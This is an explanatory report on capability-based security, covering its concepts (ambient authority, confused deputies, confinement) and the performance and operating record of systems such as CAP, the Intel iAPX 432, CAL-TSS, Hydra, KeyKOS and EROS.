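# The track record of capability-based operating systems, hardware and language runtimes

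## What a capability is and how to judge a capability system's record

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorizes stated operations on it. The resource may be a file, a region of memory, a printer or another program. In a strict capability system, a program cannot even refer to a resource without a capability for it. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965), an MIT report that appeared in a journal the following year, introduced the term. Engineers have since built processors, operating systems, programming languages and sandboxes on the idea. Most computers in everyday use still decide access by checking whose account a program runs under.

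### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* explains the difference with two Unix commands that do the same job. The first is `cp foo.txt bar.txt`. The shell, the program that interprets what the user types, starts `cp` and passes it the two file names as text. Text carries no permission, so `cp` has to request the files by name from the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel decides by checking the user's account. Since the user might type any file name, even the least authority with which `cp` could work includes access to every file the user can open.

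The other command is `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. Here the shell opens both files and starts `cat` with two file descriptors, small numbers that refer to the open files. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other, so it never needs a file name. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` also runs with the rest of the user's authority, which it doesn't need for this job. If the system removed that extra authority, the copy would still work, and a bug or a malicious change in `cat` could expose `foo.txt` or corrupt `bar.txt` but do little else.

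`cp` relies on ambient authority, which is permission that a program has because of the account it runs under, without presenting anything. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a door that opens by itself for anyone allowed through. The MIT course notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* give firewalls and web cookies as examples that don't involve files. A firewall lets traffic through because of the address it comes from, and a browser automatically attaches a site's cookie to a request.

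When the kernel checks `cp`'s request, it typically consults an access control list (ACL), a list kept with each resource saying which users or programs may use it. Levy (1984), in *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, compares ACLs and capabilities using a table with a row for each user and a column for each object, where each column is an ACL and each row is a capability list. Miller and colleagues call the common belief that the two schemes are equivalent a myth, because the table is a snapshot and leaves out how names and rights move between programs. Under ACLs, `cp` gets a name from one place and permission from another, whereas a descriptor provides both at once. Capabilities also make it easier to distinguish between programs run by the same person. Somebody has to keep an ACL's entries up to date, so designers tend to use stable entries such as user accounts, which give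 all of a person's programs the same rights. A capability system can give each running copy of a program its own rights.

ACLs do have one clear advantage, which is that they make access easier to revoke. Levy illustrates this with a safe deposit box. A bank that keeps a list of authorized people can remove a name, but a bank that issues keys cannot know whether someone who returns a key has kept a copy. In 1974 David Redell proposed solving this problem with indirection. Instead of passing on a capability for `bar.txt`, the shell could pass one for a small forwarding object that relays each request to `bar.txt`, and later tell the forwarder to stop. That cuts off the recipient and anyone to whom the recipient passed the reference. However, a list of programs with direct access to `bar.txt` then no longer includes every program that can affect it. Miller and Shapiro treat this as a fault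 in the way security analysts count access. An officer investigating a break-in would still want to know which programs could affect the file, and would have to study the forwarders' behaviour to find out.

### Dennis and Van Horn's proposal

Dennis and Van Horn wrote about computers that run many people's computations at once, with shared memory and devices. Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures* describes their design for a hypothetical supervisor (roughly what is now called a kernel). Each computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry names an object and records the permitted operations, which for a block of memory are read, read/execute, read/write, execute only, or read/write/execute. Another bit marks the owner, who may delete the object. Programs refer to an entry by its position in the list, and only the supervisor can change the list. Together, the entries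 define what is now called a protection domain, the set of resources that running code can reach at a given moment.

To copy a file under this design, the shell would create an "inferior sphere", a subordinate domain that starts with an empty C-list, and grant it three capabilities: execute access to the copying code, read access to the source, and read/write access to the destination (the scheme has no write-only right). The copying code could then access nothing else, and the shell could remove any of the three grants later. Dennis and Van Horn intended inferior spheres for debugging as much as for protection against malice, since a faulty program in one cannot damage its author's other work.

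They also proposed protected procedures, which let two parties cooperate without trusting each other. The owner of a procedure hands out an "entry" capability, which lets its holder call the procedure but gives no other access to its domain. The procedure runs with its owner's C-list, plus one capability that the caller passes as a parameter. Neither party can access the other's remaining objects. A file is an ordinary block of memory that lasts because some long-lived directory holds a capability for it.

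### Confused deputies and confinement

Suppose an administrator lets `cp` write to a usage log that ordinary users cannot alter. If a user then names the log as the destination of a copy, `cp` uses its own permission to overwrite it. A program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority is called a confused deputy.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case at the timesharing company Tymshare in the late 1970s. The company had given a compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could record statistics there, but the directory also held the billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler destroyed the billing data. Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and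 some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's, but soon found applications that needed to choose among more than two sets of authority. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one reference for its statistics and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user who could not open the billing file would have no reference to it to supply. Hardy was the senior architect of a company with its own capability system, and he says he changed inessential details. The story is good evidence that the failure can happen and is awkward to patch, but it doesn't show how common the failure is.

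Confinement is the guarantee that a program cannot pass information or authority out except through channels it was given. If `cat` starts fresh with only two descriptors, it can send the contents of `foo.txt` only to `bar.txt`, covert channels aside. The program must start fresh because one that is already running may have connections its new user cannot see. Miller and Shapiro therefore have the customer create the program from a factory, an object that contains the supplier's code and no capabilities. They compare the result to a calculator in a box with no wires coming out.

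In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) points out that a confined program can leak data indirectly, by encoding it in the bill for its services or in the load it puts on the machine. It can also use file locks. If the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, the confined program can signal a one by opening the file for reading and a zero by closing it. An accomplice can read the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Lampson calls channels that nobody intended for communication, such as the system load, covert channels. His remedies include slowing the program down and generating spurious disk traffic. A less demanding option is to limit how much can leak. Capabilities by themselves do not block such channels, and Miller and Shapiro say in a footnote that their argument ignores them.

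### Four ways to prevent forgery

A capability system fails if a program can forge a capability. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (2002) describe three kinds of defence, which rely on software, hardware and obscurity. Memory-safe languages provide a fourth kind.

The most common defence is a list that only the kernel can write. MIT's PDP-1 timesharing system of 1967 kept each program's C-list in memory that the program could not read or modify. The program referred to each capability by a handle, a number that marked its position in the list. A program gains nothing by making up a number, because the number can only select a capability the program already holds.

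Tagged memory stores capabilities among ordinary data and marks the genuine ones with hidden extra bits. Levy's chapter *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* uses IBM's System/38 as its example. The System/38 had one tag bit for every 32-bit word, and a valid capability filled four consecutive words with all four tags set. Two adjacent capabilities therefore made eight tagged words, and a program might treat the middle four as a capability. IBM prevented this by requiring every capability to start at a multiple of 16 bytes. Levy quotes Robert Fabry's 1974 prediction that tagging would win in the long run, and notes that capability lists were still ahead a decade later. Tagging has since returned in CHERI, a set of processor extensions from Cambridge University and SRI International. According to *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025), a CHERI program can derive a new capability only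 from a valid existing one, and never with greater rights.

A memory-safe language can enforce capabilities without special hardware, because its programs cannot turn a number into a reference. References then serve as object capabilities, so code can act only on the objects it holds references to. Miller and Shapiro, who use the language E as their example, consider memory safety necessary but not sufficient. C++ fails their requirements because it lets programs convert integers into pointers. Java prevents this but still fails, because its global variables let two objects communicate when neither has a reference to the other. A program also needs a way to get its first references. *Objects as Secure Capabilities* (Duffy, 2015) describes a system in which a program lists what it needs in a manifest and its main function receives the corresponding objects when it starts.

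The last method is to make capabilities too hard to guess. In Amoeba, a distributed operating system from Amsterdam, a capability was a 128-bit value with, as its co-designer Mullender put it, enough randomness and cryptography to defeat guessing. User programs stored and sent these values themselves, which suits a network that no single kernel controls. After eight years of developing and using Amoeba, Tanenbaum, van Renesse and colleagues (1990) counted capabilities among the things they had done right. But such a capability can go anywhere data can, and in 1984 Earl Boebert described an attack that uses this. A program with low clearance writes a capability into a file that a program with high clearance may read, and the second program then uses it to send secrets to the lower level. Miller and colleagues show that the attack fails where the system can tell capabilities from data, as systems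 with kernel lists and E both can. Systems based on secret values need extra mechanisms to stop it.

Linux uses the word "capabilities" differently, for pieces of the administrator's power attached to a process as flags. A developer moving cloud software to the FreeBSD operating system wanted to know which rights in Capsicum, FreeBSD's capability mechanism, matched five of these flags. *Re: Linux capabilities to Capsicum* (2022), a message to a FreeBSD mailing list, answered that the two hardly correspond, because a Linux flag works without the process presenting anything. That makes it ambient authority. If `cp` ran with the flag CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, it could overwrite the system's own programs.

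### The systems and the tests

For systems up to 1981, this report uses Levy's dates, which mark when a system was designed or introduced. For KeyKOS, Amoeba, EROS and Capsicum, it uses the year of an early published description, and for CHERI, the year the project started. Edge gives 1975 for Intel's iAPX 432, probably because work on it began well before its release.

| Year | System | What it is |
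|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor | Design on paper |
| 1967 | MIT PDP-1 timesharing system | First running system to follow that design |
| 1967 | Chicago Magic Number Machine | First attempt at capability hardware |
| 1968 | CAL-TSS | Operating system at Berkeley |
| 1969 | Plessey System 250 | First industrial capability computer |
| 1970 | CAP | Cambridge research computer |
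| 1971 | Hydra | Multiprocessor operating system at Carnegie Mellon |
| 1978 | IBM System/38 | Commercial computer with tagged memory |
| 1981 | Intel iAPX 432 | Object-based microprocessor |
| 1985 | KeyKOS | Capability operating system from Key Logic |
| 1986 | Amoeba | Distributed operating system |
| 1999 | EROS | Research operating system |
| 2010 | Capsicum | Capability mode for FreeBSD |
| 2010 | CHERI | Processor extensions with tagged memory |

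The seL4 kernel, Google's Fuchsia operating system, Hardened JavaScript and the WebAssembly system interface belong to the same line.

Three tests of success apply to every system: it shipped, it is still in use, and capabilities still control access in it. The Chicago machine fails the first test because its builders never completed it. The PDP-1 system passes the first, and students worked on it until the mid-1970s, but it did not outlast that decade. This is weak evidence against capabilities, since the machine had 12K words of memory and served five typewriters. The third test is needed because a mechanism can survive while something else controls access. File descriptors are everywhere in Unix, and Miller and colleagues rate them as nearly capabilities, but the user's account determines which files a program can open.

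Several kinds of evidence bear on these tests and on whether the designs work. A benchmark can measure the overhead of capability checks on a particular machine and workload, but not whether they stop an attacker. A proof can rule out a class of failures, but only for the chosen model and properties. A product history can show that customers bought a design and that engineers could maintain it, though it rarely separates the effect of capabilities from that of price or timing. An adoption count can show how many programs or devices use a mechanism, but not how much authority they give up. An attack record can show which defences failed and how, but the absence of successful attacks may only mean that few people tried.

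## Benchmarks of capability hardware in the 1970s and 1980s

Most of the early evidence on the performance overhead of capability hardware comes from two machines, the Cambridge CAP computer and Intel's iAPX 432. Both checked a capability on every memory access, so inefficient checks slowed the whole program. Cambridge used CAP as a working computer for years. The 432 sold badly and ran programs far more slowly than its rivals, and engineers still disagree about how much capabilities were to blame.

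### From a capability to a word of memory

Roger Needham and Maurice Wilkes began the CAP project in 1970, and the machine went into service in 1976. According to Levy's chapter *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, CAP divided memory into segments, blocks of up to 64K words that held either data or capabilities but never both. A running procedure could use up to 16 capability segments, with at most 256 capabilities in each. An address therefore had three parts: the number of a capability segment, the position of a capability within it, and the position of a word in the segment that capability referred to.

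Suppose a user program asks for word 10 of a data segment, using capability 5 in its capability segment 2. That capability contains no memory address. It refers to an entry in a resource list belonging to the process, and the entry refers in turn to a capability of the parent process. For every user process the parent was the Master Coordinator, the program in charge of the hardware, and only its list contained real addresses. The processor therefore reads:

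1. capability 5 in the program's capability segment 2;
2. the entry in the process's resource list;
3. the Master Coordinator's capability;
4. the entry in the Master Coordinator's list, which gives the segment's location;
5. word 10 itself.

At each step the processor kept only the rights that both the old and the new entry allowed. The first four reads were overhead, which CAP's designers accepted because they wanted any process to be able to create subprocesses and control their memory without calling the operating system. A parent could write anything into a child's lists, since the chain always led back through the parent's own capabilities. Each further generation would have added two more reads, but in practice the system used only two levels, and its designers later felt they had overemphasized the process tree. With one system-wide table, as on the Plessey 250, two overhead reads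 would in principle have been enough.

CAP avoided most of these reads with a cache of 64 recently used capabilities and the memory locations they led to. The cache filled quickly because each capability also needed entries for the capability segment and for the lists of the process and its parent. Whenever a program changed a capability in memory, the hardware had to discard any cached entry that depended on it. Levy's count of memory references shows where the overhead arose, but he gives no timings to show how much it slowed real programs.

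The 432 took a shorter route, which Levy's chapter *The Intel iAPX 432* describes. An Intel capability, or "access descriptor", was a 32-bit word containing some rights and two 12-bit numbers. Before fetching a byte, the processor read the access descriptor and used the first number to find an entry in a directory of tables. That entry located a table, and the second number selected a 16-byte record in it with the object's address and length.

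That makes three lookups before the byte itself. Levy points out that the two table lookups are comparable to what any conventional virtual memory system needs, so only reading the access descriptor was extra. The tables also held a single record of each object's location, so the system could move an object by changing that record, however many programs held capabilities for it.

### Calling a protected procedure

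CAP's protected procedures follow the proposal of Dennis and Van Horn. A caller that holds the "enter" capability places its arguments in a segment called N and executes the ENTER instruction. The hardware then saves the caller's state in a six-word record on a stack and replaces three of the caller's capability segments with the procedure's own. One covers the shared code, another the current process's storage, and the third the particular object the procedure works on. N becomes the procedure's argument segment. Execution begins at a fixed point, so the caller cannot jump into the middle of the code. A RETURN instruction restores the old segments.

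A message port illustrates the use of a protected procedure. The procedure can reach the port's data through its third segment, while the caller can only call it to send or receive. Cached capabilities stayed valid across the call, so calling a short procedure did not empty the cache. Even so, the designers made little use of protected procedures for individual objects inside the operating system, because each new object needed its own instance of the procedure and a description of it on disk, which they considered too much overhead. They instead used a kind of capability that had less overhead and that software interpreted by convention.

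On the 432, every CALL instruction gave the called procedure a new context object, a record with its working stack and the access descriptors through which it could reach everything else. This applied even to calls between two procedures in the same module with nearly the same access. On early prototypes, a call took 300 microseconds. Intel later had the operating system prepare a chain of empty contexts in advance, so the hardware could take the next one. According to Levy, this and related changes brought the time below 100 microseconds.

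### Why the 432 was slow

In early benchmarks, the Intel 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as Digital's VAX-11/780 minicomputer to run small programs such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues set out to explain these results in *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (1985) by running the benchmarks on Intel's simulator, which traced the chip's work cycle by cycle. Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen extended the analysis in *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432* (1988). Smotherman summarizes their estimates in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*.

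| Cause | Estimated cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ada compiler | 25–35% of throughput | 1988 study, in Smotherman |
| Design of the instruction set | A further 5–10% of throughput | 1988 study, in Smotherman |
| Waiting for memory | 25–40% of processor time | Colwell and colleagues |
| New protected context on every call | The Dhrystone benchmark would run 20% faster with unprotected calls where appropriate | Colwell and colleagues |
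| Waiting for the instruction decoder | 3% of processor time | Colwell and colleagues |
| The 432's style of object orientation, after repairs to the rest | A factor of two to three | 1988 study, in Smotherman |

The slowdowns overlap and are measured in different ways, so they cannot be added up. Several have little to do with capabilities. The compiler did almost no optimization. It recalculated values it already had and repeatedly changed the set of objects the program could reach when it didn't need to. The chip had no data cache and no registers for a procedure's local data, so it went to memory for nearly everything. Addresses and data shared 16 pins, and Intel's standard development system used a slow bus designed more for reliability than speed. Instructions varied from 6 to 321 bits and could begin at any bit, so the decoder had to work through them piece by piece.

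The last row of the table is the most important for capabilities. Even with a better compiler, wider buses, registers and a cache for access descriptors, the 1988 study still found that the 432's approach made programs two to three times slower. This large slowdown reflects more than capability checks. The 432 also treated processes and processors as objects, and its hardware took part in scheduling, storage allocation and message passing. Some of this hardware support improved performance. Colwell and colleagues cite a 1983 paper in which the 432's built-in message passing was much faster than an equivalent in software. A simpler capability machine would not necessarily slow programs as much as the 432 did.

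By a rough calculation, recovering the 30–45% of throughput lost to the compiler and instruction set would make programs about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. Removing the object-orientation penalty as well would make them roughly 3 to 5.5 times as fast. The VAX was 10 to 20 times as fast, so a good part of the gap must come from the memory system, the missing registers and caches, and the VAX being a full-sized minicomputer.

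Colwell did not blame object orientation for the failure. In 1995 newsgroup posts that Smotherman reproduces, he wrote that the 432 "was slow because it got some basic things wrong." He also replied to the computer designer Gordon Bell, who had blamed the address tables. The 432 cached only four address translations, and Colwell says a miss set off a search through seven levels of tables. (Levy counts fewer steps, perhaps because he starts from an access descriptor the processor has already located.) Bell thought this design would obviously cripple the machine, but Colwell never saw the effect in his simulations.

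The 1988 study concluded that the chip's performance was "dominated, in large part, by artifacts and not by concepts", with artifacts such as the missing caches. Cantrill's *Revisiting the Intel 432* (2008) accepts the study's measurements but argues that the concepts produced the artifacts. In his account, the object model took up so much of the chip that Intel left out ordinary features, and it relied on a clever compiler that nobody had written. Smith (2015), in *resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, reads the study as supporting a middle position, in which the limited chip area of the late 1970s forced some of the choices but not others.

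Cantrill's argument seems right about the 432 as a product. Its designers had a fixed number of transistors and used them to support objects. But the argument applies to chips of that period, and it weakens as transistors get cheaper. It also doesn't explain the bit-aligned instructions, which any processor could have had.

The 432 results come from small benchmarks. Intel designed the 432 for large systems with many processes, but the simulator was too unwieldy for programs of that size. No one built the same chip without capabilities for comparison. Colwell complained in 1995 that computer architects never get to do a design twice and can only adjust a simulator and watch what changes.

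### The 2026 pi test

In 2026 the hobbyist MarkTheQuasiEngineer built a small computer around a 432 and used it to calculate 2,048 digits of pi. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* reports that an Intel 8086 running the same algorithm took 2.5 times as long. This was surprising because the 432 had a reputation for being slower than both the 8086 and the VAX. The hobbyist suspects that reputation was due more to poor compilers than to the basic design.

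The test supports part of Colwell's analysis, since it shows that the 432 could do arithmetic at a respectable speed with hand-written machine code. But it left out most of what made the chip slow. The program used direct addressing, which avoids the extra memory reads of the 432's more elaborate addressing modes. According to a comment that appears to come from the hobbyist, it also ran in a single context, so it avoided the overhead of the protected calls that compiled programs made all the time. David Chisnall adds in a forum thread on the article that a pi program is almost entirely arithmetic and does no memory management, though he says he knows the 432 mostly second-hand.

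The new computer also wasn't Intel's development system, and may not have had the same bus delays. Hackaday doesn't give the two processors' clock speeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2.5 figure comes from the design. The older benchmarks are still valid measures of the performance customers got when they compiled an Ada program and ran it on Intel's equipment.

### Removing the lookups

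Later designers tried to keep the protection while eliminating the table lookups. *Improving security and performance for capability systems* (Karger, 1988) describes experiments at Cambridge with the microcode of a small VAX. Karger studied the hashed page table, which IBM's System/38 already used. The processor computes a position in a single table from the address, and looks further only when two addresses map to the same position. Karger also examined ways to keep cached translations when switching between protection domains, for example by labelling each with its address space number.

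Karger's thesis focuses particularly on calls from one domain to another. A system that assumes no trust between the two sides saves and clears all the registers on such a call, so that neither side can see values left by the other, and checks every argument. Karger proposed adjusting this work to the degree of trust between them. For instance, if a procedure trusts its caller not to misuse leftover values, the system has less to clear on return.

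Guarded pointers went further and eliminated capability tables. Carter, Keckler and Dally (1994), in *Hardware Support for Fast Capability-based Addressing*, designed them for the M-Machine, an MIT computer whose processors could switch threads on every cycle, leaving no time to load new protection tables. A guarded pointer is a 64-bit word plus a hidden tag bit, with 4 bits for permissions, 6 for the segment length and 54 for the address.

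The length field makes the bounds check simple. Every segment's size is a power of two, and every segment starts at a multiple of its size. If the length field contains 12, the segment has 2¹² = 4,096 bytes. The last 12 bits of the address then give the position within the segment, and the other 42 are the same throughout the segment. When a program adds something to the pointer, the hardware compares those 42 bits before and after, and raises an exception if they differ. It can check permissions and bounds before a load or store begins, without consulting any table. The system still has to translate virtual addresses into physical ones, as an ordinary computer does, but the M-Machine does so only when the data is not in the cache.

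The tag bit adds about 1.5% to the memory, one bit for every 64. Segment sizes are also restricted, so a program that needs 4,097 bytes must take a segment of 8,192 or divide its data. Because the pointer contains the address, the system has no central record it can change to move an object or withdraw access to it. It must instead alter the address translation for the affected memory or find every copy of the pointer. CHERI also keeps bounds and permissions in tagged pointers, so revocation is an issue there too.

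### What remained expensive

Guarded pointers show that capabilities can work without the long chains of lookups used on CAP and the 432. Those lookups supported other features, such as a parent's control over its subprocesses or the ability to move objects freely, which a design could omit or provide in another way.

Reducing the overhead of crossing between domains is harder. On the M-Machine, a program can enter a protected subsystem with a single jump, which protects the subsystem from its caller. Protecting the caller as well requires storing its live pointers in a separate segment, erasing them from the registers, and reloading them on return. Some work of this kind is unavoidable when each side must be protected from the other, but the designer decides how often it happens, and Intel made a poor choice by requiring a new context on every call.

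A reader commenting on the Hackaday article, who reports having worked at Intel during the 432's development, considers domain crossing too slow for any general-purpose computer. The reader also describes leading work on a successful Honeywell transaction system that ran on hardware with protection domains, and attributes its speed to careful placement of the boundaries. This recollection is unverified, but it fits the measurements. A program that crosses a boundary once per transaction is slowed far less by slow calls than one that crosses it for every small procedure.

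## Performance and operating experience of capability kernels from Hydra to EROS

CAP and the 432 checked a capability on every memory access. Other designers used ordinary processors, left loads and stores to the standard memory hardware, and had a software kernel check a capability only when a program asked for something outside its own memory. This moved the overhead to kernel calls and switches between protection domains, both of which were slow in the early kernels. By 1999 EROS had mostly solved the speed problem, but hardly anyone had written programs for it.

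### CAL-TSS at Berkeley

CAL-TSS ran on a Control Data 6400 mainframe between 1968 and 1971. Two of its designers, Lampson and Sturgis, give a frank account of it in *Reflections on an Operating System Design* (1976). About a dozen people put 20 person-years into the system, which was written entirely in machine language, and only a part-time adviser had worked on an operating system before. They had hoped to serve 200 people doing simple interactive work, but the finished system supported about 15 because it ran out of space in the machine's large secondary memory.

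Lampson and Sturgis count capabilities among the successes because they gave the system one consistent way to name objects and control access to them. The kernel was also reliable. In its last three months, the system ran for at least eight hours each working day and crashed 18 times. Software above the kernel caused 14 of those crashes, hardware probably caused three, and one remained unexplained. The team wrote a simulator for Control Data's own operating system as an ordinary user program in about three person-months. The simulator ran a wide variety of existing programs unchanged.

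Speed was a problem. The simplest kernel operation took about 250 microseconds, and switching to another domain took longer. A program that only read a disk file at full speed spent about half its time on small kernel operations. The designers thought that special treatment for the most common operations could have halved the time they took. Other delays had little to do with capabilities. For instance, the team wanted to bill users for exactly the memory they occupied, so the system removed disk data from memory right after use and then had to fetch popular directories repeatedly.

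The most serious problem with capabilities themselves was storing them on disk. The kernel treated the disk as a plain input/output device, so it could write out the bits of a C-list but could not safely read them back as capabilities, because any error in the software that managed the disk could forge one. The team compromised by allowing only files and directories on disk. Everything else disappeared at each restart, which happened at least once a day, so the designers had to invent substitutes such as "name tags", permanent numbers that stood for temporary kernel objects. They worked out a better scheme only after the project had ended.

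Funding ran out in November 1971, when the system was still too slow and too hard to use for the computer center to adopt. Lampson and Sturgis blame the number of untested ideas, inexperienced management, and their own failure to see that "a kernel is not the same thing as an operating system". They badly underestimated the work needed to make the system usable by ordinary programmers, and thought Hydra's developers had done the same.

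### Typed objects in Hydra

Carnegie Mellon wrote Hydra for C.mmp, a multiprocessor with up to 16 PDP-11 minicomputers. A Hydra object has a type, some data and a list of capabilities, and programmers can define new types. If someone defines a type for print queues, a user might hold a capability that lets them add a job to one queue but not read or change the queue's contents directly.

To add a job, the user calls a procedure belonging to the type and passes this capability. The procedure contains a template that specifies the required object type and the rights the caller must have. If the capability matches, the kernel creates a new protection domain, called a local name space, for this one call. The domain contains the procedure's own capabilities and the user's capability for the queue. In a step that Hydra's designers called rights amplification, the queue capability in this domain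 gains the rights the procedure needs to change the contents, but the user never receives these extra rights.

Building a domain for every call is slow. CAL-TSS mostly kept its domains between calls, and Lampson and Sturgis write that it switched domains considerably faster than Hydra. A switch on CAL-TSS took more than 250 microseconds, so a protected call on Hydra must have taken longer. Lampson and Sturgis give no exact figure for Hydra, and Hydra's slower processors probably account for part of the difference.

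According to Mashburn's *The C.mmp/Hydra Project*, the computer science department used Hydra as a general resource from mid-1975, for timesharing and for large jobs such as speech recognition. Hydra also needed modified hardware. During a protected call, the kernel left information about the caller on the stack, so the builders added a register to each processor to keep the called procedure from accessing that part of memory.

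### Keys, domains and factories in KeyKOS

Tymshare, the company in Hardy's confused deputy story, began developing KeyKOS in 1975 so that customers who did not trust one another could share a machine. KeyKOS calls its capabilities keys. Hardy (1985) explains in *KeyKOS Architecture* that a domain combines a process with its protection domain. It has 16 general slots for keys, and special slots for its address space, its allowance of processor time and a "keeper", another domain that handles its errors. The program refers to a key by its slot number, as with a C-list.

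A KeyKOS program affects anything outside its own memory by invoking a key. The kernel delivers a message containing a number, up to 4,096 bytes of data and up to four keys. If the caller wants an answer, the kernel makes one of those keys a "resume key", which works only once. The recipient isn't told who called it, and the only authority it gains is the keys in the message. A call takes little work because the recipient already exists and the kernel never stores messages. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues) puts a call at about 200 instructions on an IBM System/370. A later paper, *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues), gives 90 instructions for the message transfer on the same kind of machine.

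The factory that Miller and Shapiro use for confinement contains no capabilities. A KeyKOS factory may contain some, so a customer needs a way to check them. Suppose a supplier has a secret algorithm for analysing sales figures, and the customer has secret figures to analyse. The supplier puts the algorithm in a factory, along with any capabilities it needs, and gives the customer a capability to the factory. The customer can use the algorithm but not read it, and wants to know that it cannot send the figures to the supplier.

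The customer therefore passes the factory key to a factory of their own, which checks the keys the supplier installed. Some keys are harmless. A "sense key", for example, lets its holder read a structure but not change it. It also weakens any key read through it in the same way, so the holder cannot use it to send anything out. Any other key to something outside is a "hole". If the supplier had included a key to its own storage, the program could copy the sales figures there, and the check would fail. If the check succeeds, the factory builds the program using the customer's storage. The customer must trust the factory mechanism, but not the supplier's code.

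This check is possible because KeyKOS keeps keys separate from data, so the factory can find them. The check does not rule out covert channels. Rajunas and colleagues acknowledge that a program could signal by affecting how long another program waits for a shared page, though they argue that other activity would tend to obscure the signal. The security-critical code was about 50,000 lines, half in the kernel and half in ordinary domains.

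KeyKOS began running commercial applications on an IBM 4341 in January 1983, and Bomberger and colleagues report intervals of more than a year between failures. But in Schnabel's mailing-list thread *Questions about KeyKOS* (2019), Bill Frantz, one of the original developers, recalls that customers used KeyKOS only for custom-built applications, each running alone on a real or virtual machine. The commercial record is therefore good evidence of reliability, but much weaker evidence of how KeyKOS would have handled hostile customers sharing one machine, which it was designed to do.

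McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984, and a new company, Key Logic, took over KeyKOS in 1985. Key Logic rewrote the kernel in C and moved it to Motorola processors. Mark Miller recalls in the same thread that the Motorola workstation was little used, and mentions another port, to Sun computers, called GuardOS. Bomberger and colleagues, writing after nine years of production use, direct enquiries to Hardy instead of Key Logic, which may mean the company was no longer selling the system.

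### Saving the whole machine

KeyKOS solved CAL-TSS's disk problem by making everything persistent. Programs see a single permanent memory and never deal with the disk. Every few minutes the kernel saves a checkpoint of the whole system, including running programs and their keys:

1. It briefly stops all processes and finds the pages that have changed, without writing anything to disk.
2. It restarts the processes and writes the changed pages to one of two checkpoint areas.
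3. Once that checkpoint is complete, it makes the other area current and gradually moves the saved pages to their permanent locations.

If the power fails, the system resumes from the last complete checkpoint. At a trade show in 1990, Key Logic unplugged its Unix system whenever visitors asked. The system was running again within 30 seconds of getting power back, with all its windows on the screen.

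Persistence helped security because capabilities never had to leave the kernel's control. A system that loses its capabilities at shutdown needs a program to hand them out again at startup, and that program must have access to everything it hands out. KeyKOS needed such a program only during the first installation. A checkpoint also saves a consistent state of the whole machine, so after a crash, any half-updated file is restored along with the program that was updating it.

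Persistence also had disadvantages. A restart normally clears many software problems, but a persistent system restores them. Jonathan Shapiro, who led the work on EROS, gives the example of a high-priority process that runs out of control. If the tool for stopping it has too low a priority to run, rebooting restores the same situation. Databases also need more than periodic checkpoints, since a bank can't lose several minutes of confirmed transactions, so KeyKOS let programs save individual pages immediately. Unix programmers were used to files, startup and shutdown, and Bomberger and colleagues admit that a single permanent memory required "a fundamental shift in perspective".

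### Running Unix on KeyKOS

Key Logic tried to reduce this barrier with KeyNIX, a version of Unix that ran on KeyKOS. One developer wrote it in six months without consulting the Unix source code. It ran existing compilers, shells and the X Window System, although it had no networking and some programs needed relinking. Bomberger and colleagues compared it with Mach 2.5, which the workstation's manufacturer supplied.

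| Operation | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the process number | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second |
| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second |
| Create and end a process | 64 per second | 10 per second |
| Load a new program | 151 per second | 12 per second |
| Grow and shrink memory | 2,564 per second | 181 per second |
| Send data through a pipe and back | 0.588 MB per second | 1.05 MB per second |
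| Write and read a 1 MB file ten times | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

The slow results came from crossing boundaries between domains. KeyNIX used a separate domain for each file's record, which added four domain switches to the innermost loop of file name lookup. The developers had deliberately tried an extreme design, and concluded that a single domain for the whole file system would probably have been faster than Mach. Pipes were slow because KeyNIX put an extra domain at each end to handle Unix signals.

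Some of the fast results don't show that capabilities are efficient. A program's write to a file never directly causes KeyKOS to write to disk, so the file test mainly measured its persistent memory. The test took only 4.4 seconds even with a checkpoint running at the same time. The developers call the comparison limited and say a serious evaluation would need more careful analysis. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a capability kernel has to be slow at everything.

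KeyNIX ran Unix programs but kept Unix's security problems. Each Unix process had its own copy of the code that handled Unix system calls, and each copy held a key to the root of the Unix file system. A program such as `cp` still opened files by name. KeyKOS could isolate one Unix system from another, but programs inside KeyNIX were not limited to the keys they needed.

### EROS against Linux

EROS was a new implementation of the KeyKOS design for Pentium processors. *EROS* (Shapiro, Smith and Farber, 1999) compared the system with Linux using small tests of similar operations. The times below come from the slides for their talk and are for a 400 MHz Pentium II.

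| Operation | Linux | EROS |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial system call | 0.7 µs | 1.6 µs |
| Page fault | 67 µs | 3.67 µs |
| Grow a program's memory | 31.74 µs | 20.42 µs |
| Switch between processes | 1.26 µs | 1.19 µs |
| Create a process | 1.92 ms | 0.664 ms |
| Pipe delay | 8.34 µs | 5.66 µs |
| Move 1 GB through a pipe | 3.85 s | 3.56 s |

EROS was faster than Linux on six of the seven tests. It took more than twice as long for a trivial system call, probably because every request to EROS is a capability invocation and goes through the same general procedure. The page fault comparison fairly uses the older Linux 2.0.34 kernel, since a temporary bug made the newer one slower, and EROS was still 18 times as fast.

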